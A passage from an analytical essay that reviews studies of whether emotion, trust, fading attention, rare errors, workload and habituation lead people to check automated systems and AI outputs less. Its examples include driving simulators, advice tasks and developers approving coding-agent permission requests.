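In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured trust, obedience and awareness of the road in one experiment. Three groups of 16 students spent 12 minutes writing about a happy memory, an angry memory or what they had done the day before, with a different topic for each group. They then took two drives in a simulated automated car. On each drive, a small humanoid robot beside them announced hazards and sometimes asked them to take over. One robot was always right, while the other got one detail in three wrong, for instance by announcing an obstacle three miles ahead when it was a quarter of a mile away.

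| | Happy | Angry | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.75 |
| Trust based on the robot's ability | 4.38 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Trust based on an emotional bond | 2.69 | 2.13 | 2.27 |
| Times students took over, per drive | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.23 |
| Score on questions about the road | 52% | 72% | 71% |

Emotion had no significant effect on any of the three trust scales, and happy students had the lowest average on two of them. The claim in the paper's title is based on two individual statements from the scale about emotional bonds. One was that the student would miss the robot if it were no longer available. Happy students agreed with it more than angry students did (2.47 versus 1.29), but hardly more than the neutral group (2.40). Emotion had a significant overall effect on only one of the 24 questionnaire scales, a rating of physical effort, and chance alone would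 produce about one such result.

Emotion didn't significantly affect how often students took over either (p = .16). Each drive contained only three requests and most students were already obeying them, so happiness had little room to increase obedience. Obedience is also an odd measure of reliance here, because a student who followed the robot's request took the wheel and so relied less on the car. The unreliable robot got details wrong, such as the distance or whether the problem was rain or fog, so the experiment couldn't show whether happy people follow bad advice.

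The clearest difference was in what students noticed. Zieger and colleagues paused each drive twice and asked students what they could see, what it meant and what would happen next. Happy students scored almost one standard deviation below the neutral group. These questions measure something close to vigilance, but they don't show whether students checked the robot's statements against the road. If happiness caused the difference, it did so without raising trust, which would be a different mechanism from the one in premises 2 and 3. The result also fits the valence account better than the certainty account, under which anger should also have made students less careful.

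However, it is doubtful that the "happy" students were happy. Their average happiness rose from 3.93 to 4.40 out of 7 after the writing task, which was not a significant change, and the neutral group had started at 4.56. After the task, the happy group was only about a quarter of a standard deviation happier than the neutral group. Such a small difference in mood seems unlikely to produce the large difference in awareness. With 16 people in a group, the happy group may by chance have included several students who were poor at describing traffic. Students who wrote about a good memory may also have kept daydreaming about it, so the memory, rather than their mood, may have distracted them.

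### Anxiety and trust

The Dutch year-2000 study and the online survey about automated vehicles both suggested that worry matters more than pleasure. *Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) offers some further support. The researchers asked 47 people how tense and uneasy they were, and how strongly they felt ten positive and ten negative emotions. The participants then used an automated car in a simulator for about five minutes and rated their trust in it.

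More anxious people trusted the car less (r = −.40). Trust did not correlate significantly with general positive feeling (r = .23) or general negative feeling (r = −.11). Kraus and colleagues conclude that anxiety predicts trust better than either, but the sample is too small to be sure of this, at least for positive feeling. The 95% confidence interval is −.62 to −.13 for anxiety and −.06 to .48 for positive feeling, so the true correlations could be equally strong.

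People rated their anxiety before the researchers had introduced the automated system, so some of it may have had nothing to do with the car. People with low self-esteem tended to be more anxious and to trust the car less, which suggests that the correlation partly reflects lasting differences between people. The study did not measure reliance or checking. An anxious passenger might watch the road more closely, or might be too preoccupied to notice much.

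Montague, Lee and Xu (2015), in *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems*, studied a role more like an overseer's. Two people shared a computer, and one had the keyboard and joystick while the other could only watch and advise. In one experiment, the researchers changed participants' moods and measured how they felt about the technology. People who felt more positive about the technology trusted it more. Mood also affected trust, but how much depended on those feelings, so an experiment that manipulates only mood may get different results with a system people already like than with one they don't. In another experiment, the watchers' trust depended more on how their partner interacted with them and with the technology than on their own dispositions. These results also concern trust and don't show whether the watchers caught more or fewer errors.

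### Emotion and advice from AI

Researchers at Paderborn University have studied emotion and reliance on AI advice in a series of experiments, several of which Lammert (2025), in *Human Factors in XAI*, brings together. Participants choose between gambles that carry different risks, receive a recommendation from a decision-support system, and then choose again. The usual measure of reliance in such experiments is the weight of advice:

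(final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If someone starts at 4 on a ten-point scale, receives the advice "8" and settles on 6, they have moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely.

In an early experiment, participants recalled happy or frightening events before making their choices. Only six changed their decision after hearing the system's explanation, too few to show whether emotion affects reliance. Later, Thommes, Lammert and colleagues compared people by how good or bad they felt and by how aroused they were (agitated or excited rather than calm). Aroused people relied more on advice that came with its three main reasons than on advice without an explanation, while calmer people relied more on the unexplained advice. Whether people felt good or bad had no consistent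 effect, which counts against the idea that pleasure in particular makes people defer to AI.

Arousal may have a U-shaped effect on reliance. Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* describes a 2026 paper by Thommes, Lammert and Maurice Pape that found this pattern, with moderately aroused people apparently the most critical of AI recommendations. Comparing the calmer half of a sample with the more aroused half can hide such a pattern, because each half contains some of the moderately aroused people. If the pattern is real, both boredom and excitement could make an overseer more accepting of AI recommendations. But people who take less advice haven't necessarily examined it more carefully, and they may be rejecting good advice along with bad.

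Lammert made the most direct attempt to control emotion, in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*. Lammert told some participants to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically, then made all the participants angry. They relied more on the system's advice when it came with an explanation, which gave either the three main reasons for the advice or a suggestion that emotion might have influenced their first choice. Participants told to stay neutral also relied more on the advice, and those who received both the instruction and an explanation seemed to rely on it most.

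Every participant went through the same anger task, so the experiment can't show whether anger itself changes reliance. But a technique meant to reduce the influence of emotion made people follow the machine more, which is a difficulty for the emotional explanation of over-reliance. The technique may have had this effect by calming people, or by leading them to think that being objective meant agreeing with a computer. Either way, less emotional overseers would not necessarily be more sceptical.

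These experiments also raise doubts about whether trust leads to reliance. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, Lammert and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with three reasons than when it came with none. But among those who followed it, people given no explanation reported more trust than people given three reasons.

None of this is evidence about over-reliance, because the better gamble depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to take. Someone who follows the advice hasn't clearly made a mistake, and there is no claim file to check it against. *The Impact of Affective Heuristic and Involvement on Trust in AI Agent* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, comes closer to testing over-reliance. Participants judged possible misinformation with a simulated fact-checking chatbot that gave some wrong verdicts. Li compared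 designs with stronger and weaker emotional appeal, and measured both trust based on judgements of the chatbot's ability and trust based on feelings about it.

The more appealing design increased emotional trust, even among people highly involved in the task, who might have been expected to examine the verdicts carefully. People with more emotional trust were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the design also directly affected the tendency to follow wrong verdicts. Yazan and colleagues' friendly chatbot also made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers.

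Together, these two studies provide fair evidence that an emotionally appealing presentation increases over-reliance, but weaker evidence that the user's own feelings are responsible. A warm manner might make a chatbot seem more competent, or make disagreeing with it feel rude, without making anyone happier, and Li's direct effect leaves room for such explanations. Li also measured emotional trust rather than manipulating it, so other differences between people could explain why those who had more of it followed more wrong verdicts. Li did not measure checking, and Yazan and colleagues, who did, found no clear effect on it.

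### When relying on a system produces the feeling

People may also feel good about a system because they rely on it. In 1972 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people with weak or ambiguous feelings work out what they feel by observing their own behaviour. An insurance reviewer who notices that she hasn't opened a claim file all week may conclude that she trusts the system. Skimming the reports also frees her afternoon, so some of her pleasure in the system comes from checking less.

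In Zieger and colleagues' experiment, the feelings students brought to the drives had faded by the end. Average happiness in the happy group rose by 0.47 points after the writing, then fell by 1.13 points by the end. Average anger in the angry group rose from 1.06 to 3.13 after the writing, then fell to 1.44. The students may just have been tired, since the session could last two hours, but the change shows how quickly feelings from an unrelated source can disappear once people start using a system.

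The essay *Behaviour authors emotion* (2026) examines which comes first, emotional closeness to AI or using AI in place of human company. It uses data from Kasturiratna and Hartanto, who surveyed 234 university students in Singapore twice about both. The analysis predicted each later score from both earlier scores. Earlier use predicted later closeness (β = .249), but earlier closeness did not significantly predict later use. The essay interprets this as evidence that behaviour comes before emotion, though the results do not clearly settle the order.

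In August 2026 the author withdrew that conclusion. The two surveys had been only a week apart, and in a model that allowed for measurement error, the effect of use on closeness fell to .127 and was no longer significant (p = .148). Measurement error can create a false effect in this kind of analysis because, if the first survey measures closeness imperfectly, a student's answers about use contain extra information about how close she already felt, and so seem to predict how close she feels later. The corrected data don't show whether use or closeness comes first. They also concern AI as a companion, and a person can enjoy a chatbot's company without believing its answers.

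Feeling and reliance could each increase the other. Suppose that one unit of good feeling adds a units of reliance, and that one unit of reliance adds b units of good feeling. The loop then multiplies an initial boost in feeling by

1 / (1 − a × b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.05, so the loop adds only 5% to the boost. A survey would still find that people who like the system rely on it more, but mostly because relying on it made them like it. This could explain the link between liking and reliance in Merritt's study. A similar doubt applied to the finding by Avetisyan and colleagues that confidence mediated about half the effect of good driving on trust.

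Experimenters could measure b by requiring some people to follow an aid and others to work without it, giving both groups the same results, and then asking how they felt. For an overseer, b may be fairly large. Relying on the system saves her time immediately, while the errors she lets through may never affect her, so almost all the effects of skimming that she experiences are pleasant.

### Reliance on wrong outputs

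Even a convincing effect of happiness on reliance would not show that happiness causes over-reliance. Suppose an aid gives the right answer for 80 of 100 images, and people in a neutral mood accept 70 of its answers, 64 right and 6 wrong. People in a good mood accept 80. If the ten extra answers are all right, the good mood has improved their decisions, and their over-reliance rate (the share of the aid's wrong answers they accept) is still 6 out of 20, or 30%. If the ten are all wrong, the rate rises to 80%, even though the total number of answers accepted is the same.

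Merritt suggested that liking a new system may be key to relying on it appropriately, and that designers could make people like it more by putting them in a good mood. That advice would be sensible where people reject a good system too often, but harmful where they already accept too much of what a system tells them.

None of these experiments shows that positive emotion makes people accept more wrong outputs. Merritt linked happiness to reliance only through liking and trust, and Shirase found no link. Students in the happy group noticed less of the road, but they may not have been happy. The chatbot studies changed the system's manner rather than the user's mood. The hypothesis has had few good tests, though, so it could still be true. A good test would put people in a happy or neutral mood by means unrelated to the AI system, give them the system's work with planted errors, and record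 which errors they accepted and whether they opened the evidence. If a good mood raised acceptance of wrong outputs from 40% to 50%, and each person saw one wrong output, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two driving experiments had 47 and 48 participants in total.

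## Why people check less even without emotion

Overseers have plenty of reasons to check less besides emotion. Attention fades, errors are rare, the system has earned some trust, other work is waiting, clicking "approve" becomes a habit, and checking an output can take longer than producing it. Any of these could make an overseer check less than the errors warrant, as described in premise 4, even if she has no feelings about the system. So even if an experiment showed that a good mood makes people accept more wrong outputs, emotion might still explain little of what overseers do at work.

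### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers have two names for this kind of lapse. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions generally agree that a person monitoring the system looks at it less often than they should and that failures follow. Automation bias, which Skitka's students showed in their simulated flights, means letting the system's output replace one's own search for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, traces concern about this bias to aviation and healthcare, where people have long relied on automated tools.

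Suppose an insurer lets its AI system pay small claims automatically. A reviewer who misses a duplicate payment because they left the list unread all morning is complacent. A reviewer who reads a draft rejection and approves it because the AI recommended it shows automation bias. Some cases fit both terms, such as missing an error because the system didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Both affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

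Neither term explains why someone checks less. By this definition, a "complacent" person is only someone who checked less often than they should have, even though the word suggests smugness.

### When stopping is the right decision

A check is worth making when p × d × L > c. If a check always reveals an error, this means checking whenever the probability of an error times the loss exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose a missed error costs the insurer $1,000 and opening the claim file takes $15 of the reviewer's time. If 2% of reports are wrong, each unopened report costs 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 on average, so she should open the file. If 1% are wrong, the average cost is $10, so she should stop opening files.

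If the 1% error rate is accurate, she isn't over-relying on the system when she stops checking, because across a thousand reports she lets through about $10,000 of errors and saves $15,000 of checking. So evidence that people check less as a system improves doesn't establish premise 4.

An average error rate can still mislead her. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports concern disputed claims, which the AI gets wrong much more often:

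| Reports | Share of reports | Error rate | Average loss if unopened | Worth a $15 check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0.2% | $2 | No |
| Disputed | 10% | 8.2% | $82 | Yes |
| All together | 100% | 1.0% | $10 | No |

A reviewer who can tell the two kinds of files apart opens only the disputed ones, while a reviewer who knows only the average opens none.

She also has to find out what the error rate is. The break-even rate here is 1.5%, and she would need to check about 200 reports in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Fifty clean reports are much weaker evidence than they seem. Once she stops checking, she also won't notice if an update raises the error rate to 3%. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may do something similar, relying on their previous judgement of a system instead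 of tracking how it performs now, though the experiment gave people only one task and so did not test this. An occasional check is worth more than the rule implies, because it also gives her evidence about whether the error rate is still below the break-even rate.

### Fading attention and rare errors

The study of vigilance began with radar in the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour they were detecting noticeably fewer, and this decline didn't depend on their liking or trusting the dial. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites later studies showing that people can't keep up efficient attention over hours of monitoring.

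Fading attention would explain why an overseer checks worse in the afternoon than in the morning, but it explains less well why she checks worse in her third week than in her first, since she sleeps between shifts. Her attention may also fade less than that of someone watching a pointer, because reading reports is less monotonous.

The rarity of errors better explains a change over weeks, if the reviewer gradually learns how rare they are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30% and gave up searching sooner. If the same figures held for AI reports, a system that made one-fiftieth as many errors would reduce the errors that get through only about twelvefold, from 3.5 per hundred reports to 0.3.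 *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study with a similar pattern, in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working without automation.

### A good record

Trust can also grow simply because a system has worked. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. They had read about the system's limits in the owner's manual, but their understanding of how it worked came to leave out the limits they never met on the road.

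Walker and colleagues argue that we should measure experience by the range of situations a person has met, not by time or distance. By that standard, a reviewer who has read three hundred reports on burst pipes is still a novice with the system when the first arson claim arrives. Her trust in it may be justified for pipes but too high for arson, even if emotion played no part.

However, a constant record doesn't always build trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people the output of a simulated system for finding objects in images. Those who corrected its mistakes by redrawing the boxes around objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought the system was getting worse, though its accuracy never changed. In a similar experiment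 with a system that sorted texts by topic, everyone thought it was getting better, though its accuracy didn't change either. Correcting errors may keep an overseer more sceptical than only marking them.

It is also unclear how much trust reduces checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people monitored a system less effectively the more they trusted it. But Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no correlation between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they double-checked them (r = .01). Excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question changed the correlation to −.12, which was still not significant. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, so the survey could easily have missed a weak link, though it probably would have detected a strong one.

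### Other work

In an influential 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system for engine faults while also steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. These participants missed many of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who only had to monitor the system did well. Parasuraman and Manzey's review likewise found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

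People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, often face competing demands on their attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that the agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. An agent can therefore save an overseer time but leave her with less attention for each output, especially if she uses that time to start another agent.

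### Prompts that people stop reading

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. People who see the same kind of warning repeatedly pay less attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of habituation, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve 97% if that share were harmless.

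Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Habituation could explain that decline, but so could fatigue, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. Habituation also can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many requests. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects might do better. Anthropic published the results in support of a feature that replaces most of these requests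 with an automated check, which is another reason to want a replication.

### Checking that takes longer than producing

AI can also lower the share of outputs that people check by increasing the number of outputs, even if people work just as hard. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, she can check 24 reports a day. That is every report if her department produces 24 a day, but only a quarter of them if AI raises the number to 96.

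In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from agents. *Verified, not generated* (2026) raises the same concern about teaching materials that AI writes and an expert checks. Students in a university course treated the "verified" label as a reason to trust the materials, but the label could stay in place even after the volume grew so much that the expert checked them only superficially.

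Checking can also take so much effort that people stop using a system. One participant interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) gave up using language models to find research papers because sorting the invented papers from the real ones would take "as much time or more" than searching without a model. People who chose a tool can stop using it, but an overseer whose employer sends her the outputs usually can't.

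Doubt about one's ability to verify answers has a similar effect on the decision to check. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that the share who used AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in verifying the answers fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The study interprets this as trust exceeding the ability to check. But if checks often miss errors, there is also less reason to check. If 2% of reports are wrong, a $15 check that catches four in five errors saves $16 on average and is barely worth making, while one that catches half of them saves $10 and isn't.

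### What people say they check

Survey results on verification vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what counts as verification. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. They mostly gave sensible reasons for checking some outputs and not others, such as verifying facts for a university essay but not for idle curiosity. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), at most 8% of students using AI on any assignment said they hadn't verified its output.

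However, those students' most common method was "manual reasoning". Thinking an answer through can expose a mistake in code, but it doesn't require any evidence beyond the output. In Yazan and colleagues' browsing logs, nearly a third of people never consulted a non-AI source. The low figure from the student survey is probably due to a broad definition of verification and to some students overstating how much they check.

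How much people check seems to depend heavily on circumstances. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), the share of students who reported no verification rose by 25 points, to 32.6%, when they moved from individual to team assignments. The share was 61.4% on the first team project, where only 6% ran tests. Perhaps each student assumed that a teammate would check. Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations for *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) and found that when the AI system had produced something like a document or an app, users checked facts less often (by 3.7 percentage points) and questioned the reasoning less often (by 3.1 points). A polished document may look as if it needs no checking, but users may also have tested their apps where Anthropic couldn't see them.

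Many developers admit to approving coding agents' requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). One developer said that reading them defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In Wu and colleagues' sample, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Both studies recruited volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

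### What changes with experience

A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Usage data partly support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions.

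But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they oversaw the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, although not every interruption is a sign of checking. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve each step can also redirect the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. And users who found the agent unreliable may have left long before their 750th session, which would exaggerate how much trust grew with experience.

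The two methods of oversight protect against different errors. Someone watching the agent may notice that it has misunderstood the task and stop it before it wastes an hour, but is less likely to stop a command that deletes a database in a second. People could therefore stay just as vigilant overall while checking less for the most harmful errors.

### What emotion would have to explain

Emotion has to explain differences in checking that remain when the error rate, the system's record, the workload, the number of earlier requests and the effort a check takes are the same. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. Some of the variation between developers could reflect how they feel about the agents, but skill, habit and employers'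 rules could explain it equally well.

A general good feeling about a system doesn't explain well why the same person checks some of its work carefully and some of it barely at all. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some of its actions without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of its permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but if affection for the agent stopped people from reading, it should have made them more lenient about plans too.

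Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets or running unsafe commands, but the more concerned ones were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting an agent's access. Among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These results don't rule out that worry makes people check, because concern on a questionnaire may not be the same as feeling worried when a request appears.

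Tedium could explain the uneven pattern. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues called reading and approving requests by hand "exhausting". Tedium is a feeling, but it differs from what Premises 1 and 2 describe because it is about checking, not the AI system. It would make people check less by making each check more burdensome, even if they trusted the system no more than before.

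The best evidence for the emotional explanation would be lapses that occur too early for the other explanations to apply. For example, an overseer might skim on her first morning, with a short queue and no track record to go on, because she expects to enjoy the system. Continued skimming after she learns that the error rate has tripled would also support the emotional explanation. Even then, self-interest would be a rival explanation. A reviewer who can go home when the queue is empty has a reason to skim whether or not she looks forward to the free time. Her anticipation matters only if it makes her skim more than the free time alone would.

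## The cues drivers have and AI overseers lack

Most of the experiments on feelings and trust in automation used vehicles. Premise 5 is that their results also hold for AI systems that produce text, code or advice. One reason to doubt this is that people in an automated car can tell how well it is driving without trying, because they see the road and feel the brakes. An insurance reviewer reading an AI system's draft has no comparable cues. If people's feelings about a car come from these cues, an overseer may not have the same feelings, or may have feelings unrelated to the system's accuracy.

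### What people in an automated car notice

In *Trust in what?*, Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021) used a closed track to test the effect of driving style. Eighteen people rode in a Volvo they believed was driving itself. A test driver, introduced as a technician, secretly controlled it from the back seat. On one run he drove defensively, braking gently, keeping his distance from other road users and moving over early before a turn. On the other he drove aggressively, braking roughly twice as hard, passing closer and moving over late. The researchers wanted both styles to seem competent, and the car didn't fail in either.

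In seven everyday situations, passengers rated their trust from 1 to 7. The median was 6 for the defensive driving style and 5 for the aggressive one, but the difference was significant in only three situations: stopping at a red light, stopping at a barrier and passing a cyclist. Passengers found the aggressive car less predictable, partly because it gave them little warning of what it would do. One passenger, though, described the defensive car as "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid". Trust also depended on who was nearby. At a pedestrian crossing and when passing the cyclist, passengers could see whom a mistake would hurt, and they reacted to that person's presence as well as to the driving.

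A takeover request, in which the car tells the driver to take the wheel, is a blunter cue. In one simulator experiment, 31 people rated their trust repeatedly during an automated motorway drive. Their average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 out of 7 after the first takeover request, then returned to 5.52 after the car overtook another vehicle. Sixteen of them also experienced a malfunction that made the car pull over and stop. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after one overtaking manoeuvre. In a second experiment, trust didn't fall significantly among people who had learned beforehand why malfunctions happen and what the car would do, but each group had only about a dozen people.

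Trust in a car can therefore fall and recover within minutes. The recovery may not be justified, because one faultless manoeuvre is little evidence that a malfunction won't recur, but people were at least responding to something the car had done.

In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen people watch a simulated car drive the same route normally, aggressively (it hit a kerb and overshot corners) and hesitantly (it crept along and braked too early). Trust fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one. Compared with the normal drive, discomfort rose by 1.85 points after the aggressive drive and 0.27 after the hesitant one. The participants were watching screens and couldn't be hurt, so seeing danger seems to be enough to make people uncomfortable.

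Li and colleagues also tracked where people looked, and counted 115 long looks in the normal drive, 134 in the aggressive one and 201 in the hesitant one. They suggest that the last figure may reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions. But a slower car takes longer to finish the route, which gives people more time to look at things, and the average look was shorter in the hesitant drive than in the normal one. The study therefore doesn't show that people check more when a car hesitates, and Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

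### The same cues at a desk

| What a person in a car notices | Nearest equivalent for an overseer |
|---|---|
| Braking, steering and acceleration | None, since wrong drafts arrive as smoothly as right ones |
| Distance to other road users | None until she opens the source file |
| Driving style | Writing style, which may have little to do with accuracy |
| A takeover request | A statement that the system is unsure, if it makes one |
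| A visible failure | Code that crashes, or a draft that contradicts itself |
| Danger to her own body | None, since the harm comes later and usually to someone else |

A draft that puts storm damage at $4,000 instead of $40,000 looks just like a correct one. The claimant may complain two months later, perhaps to another department. Code is a partial exception, because programmers find out promptly when a program crashes or fails a test, though not when it runs but miscalculates. People who ask for advice on their own affairs bear the consequences themselves, but someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years.

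Faulty logic is visible on the page, but a reader has to look elsewhere to discover that a fact is invented. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students wrote down why they had accepted or rejected flawed AI suggestions about their writing. Those who rejected a suggestion with faulty logic had mostly spotted the flaw. When a suggestion contained a fabrication, the explanations showed limited attention to whether it was true. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often gave only a vague endorsement.

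Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites research showing that people slow down when they read a claim that contradicts what they know, even if their task requires them to ignore the contradiction. This reaction could alert an experienced reviewer to a draft that misstates the law. It can't help her with the storm damage, because she has no prior belief about the cost of this particular roof.

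The experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues provide a rough comparison between obvious and less obvious errors. The system that people thought was getting worse put boxes around things that weren't faces, while the one they thought was getting better misclassified passages from textbooks. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the text task being more a matter of opinion. Hidden errors can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the errors. Perhaps people simply remember a box around a lamp better than a mislabelled paragraph. (The paper's summary also says that correcting the boxes lowered trust, but its detailed results show no significant difference.)

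A cue is useful only if it appears more often with wrong outputs than with right ones. Suppose that 2% of reports are wrong, and that half of the wrong reports but only one in twenty of the right ones contain dates that contradict each other. A report with contradictory dates then has a 17% chance of being wrong:

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.17

If a half-hour check finds four in five errors and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking such a report saves 1.36 hours on average, compared with 0.16 hours for a report chosen at random. Nearly all reports are fluently worded, whether right or wrong, so the chance of an error in a fluent report is still 2%.

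People do respond to contradictions when they see them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent or when the answer came with sources. Explanations in general increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Giving people the evidence they lack, such as the correct answers, can make them much better at judging whether to follow an AI. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that ended with a question people had felt sure about, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Participants who never saw the answers followed the accurate assistant no more than the wrong one, apparently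 because even full conversations gave them too little evidence of whether the assistant was right.

### Appraisals without evidence

Missing cues could also change the appraisals that emotions depend on, such as how certain a person feels. A passenger gets new evidence every second because she can see whether the car does what she expected, so an hour without surprises is real evidence that it is driving well. A reviewer receives a complete draft and has no next move to predict. She may feel just as reassured after a morning without surprises, but if the errors look like correct work, a bad system wouldn't have surprised her either.

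Hard braking also makes it obvious to passengers that their safety is at stake. The reviewer knows that a wrong payment could leave a family unable to repair their house, but she sees nothing that makes one draft seem more important than the next. The length of the queue affects her own goals more immediately. If a draft seems irrelevant to those goals, Lazarus's theory predicts that she will feel nothing about it.

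Responsibility is also less obvious to the reviewer than to the driver. A takeover request marks the moment when the driver becomes responsible for what happens next. The reviewer gets no such signal, and she shares responsibility with the supplier, the payments team and the manager who bought the system. She can be formally responsible for every draft without ever feeling that a particular one is up to her. By the time someone finds an error, it may be hard to establish who should have caught it.

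These are inferences from the theory. Ekman and colleagues measured trust, and Li and colleagues measured trust, discomfort and perceived competence, but neither team asked people to rate certainty, relevance to their goals or responsibility.

### What people use instead

People still have to judge AI outputs somehow, and the most obvious cue is the writing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out that polished prose used to take education and editing, so it was some evidence that the writer had taken care. Generative AI makes such prose almost effortless to produce, but readers may still treat it as evidence of care, a problem the paper calls the "Fluency Trap". Kubsch similarly argues that confident, fluent prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is.

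*Lost Before Translation* (2026) offers some experimental support. Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. They found both texts more credible after AI systems had repeatedly passed them on to one another, although this added no evidence about sweeteners. They also found the cautious text's level of confidence more appropriate in the passed-on version (4.74) than in the original (3.72). However, their intentions to act did not change in proportion, so wording may affect what people think of a text more than what they do about it.

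A language model's answers can also come with estimates of their uncertainty, the closest equivalent to a car's takeover request. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the most uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

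Shading the uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With the diagram, people followed a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. A display meant to make people careful may therefore make them less careful.

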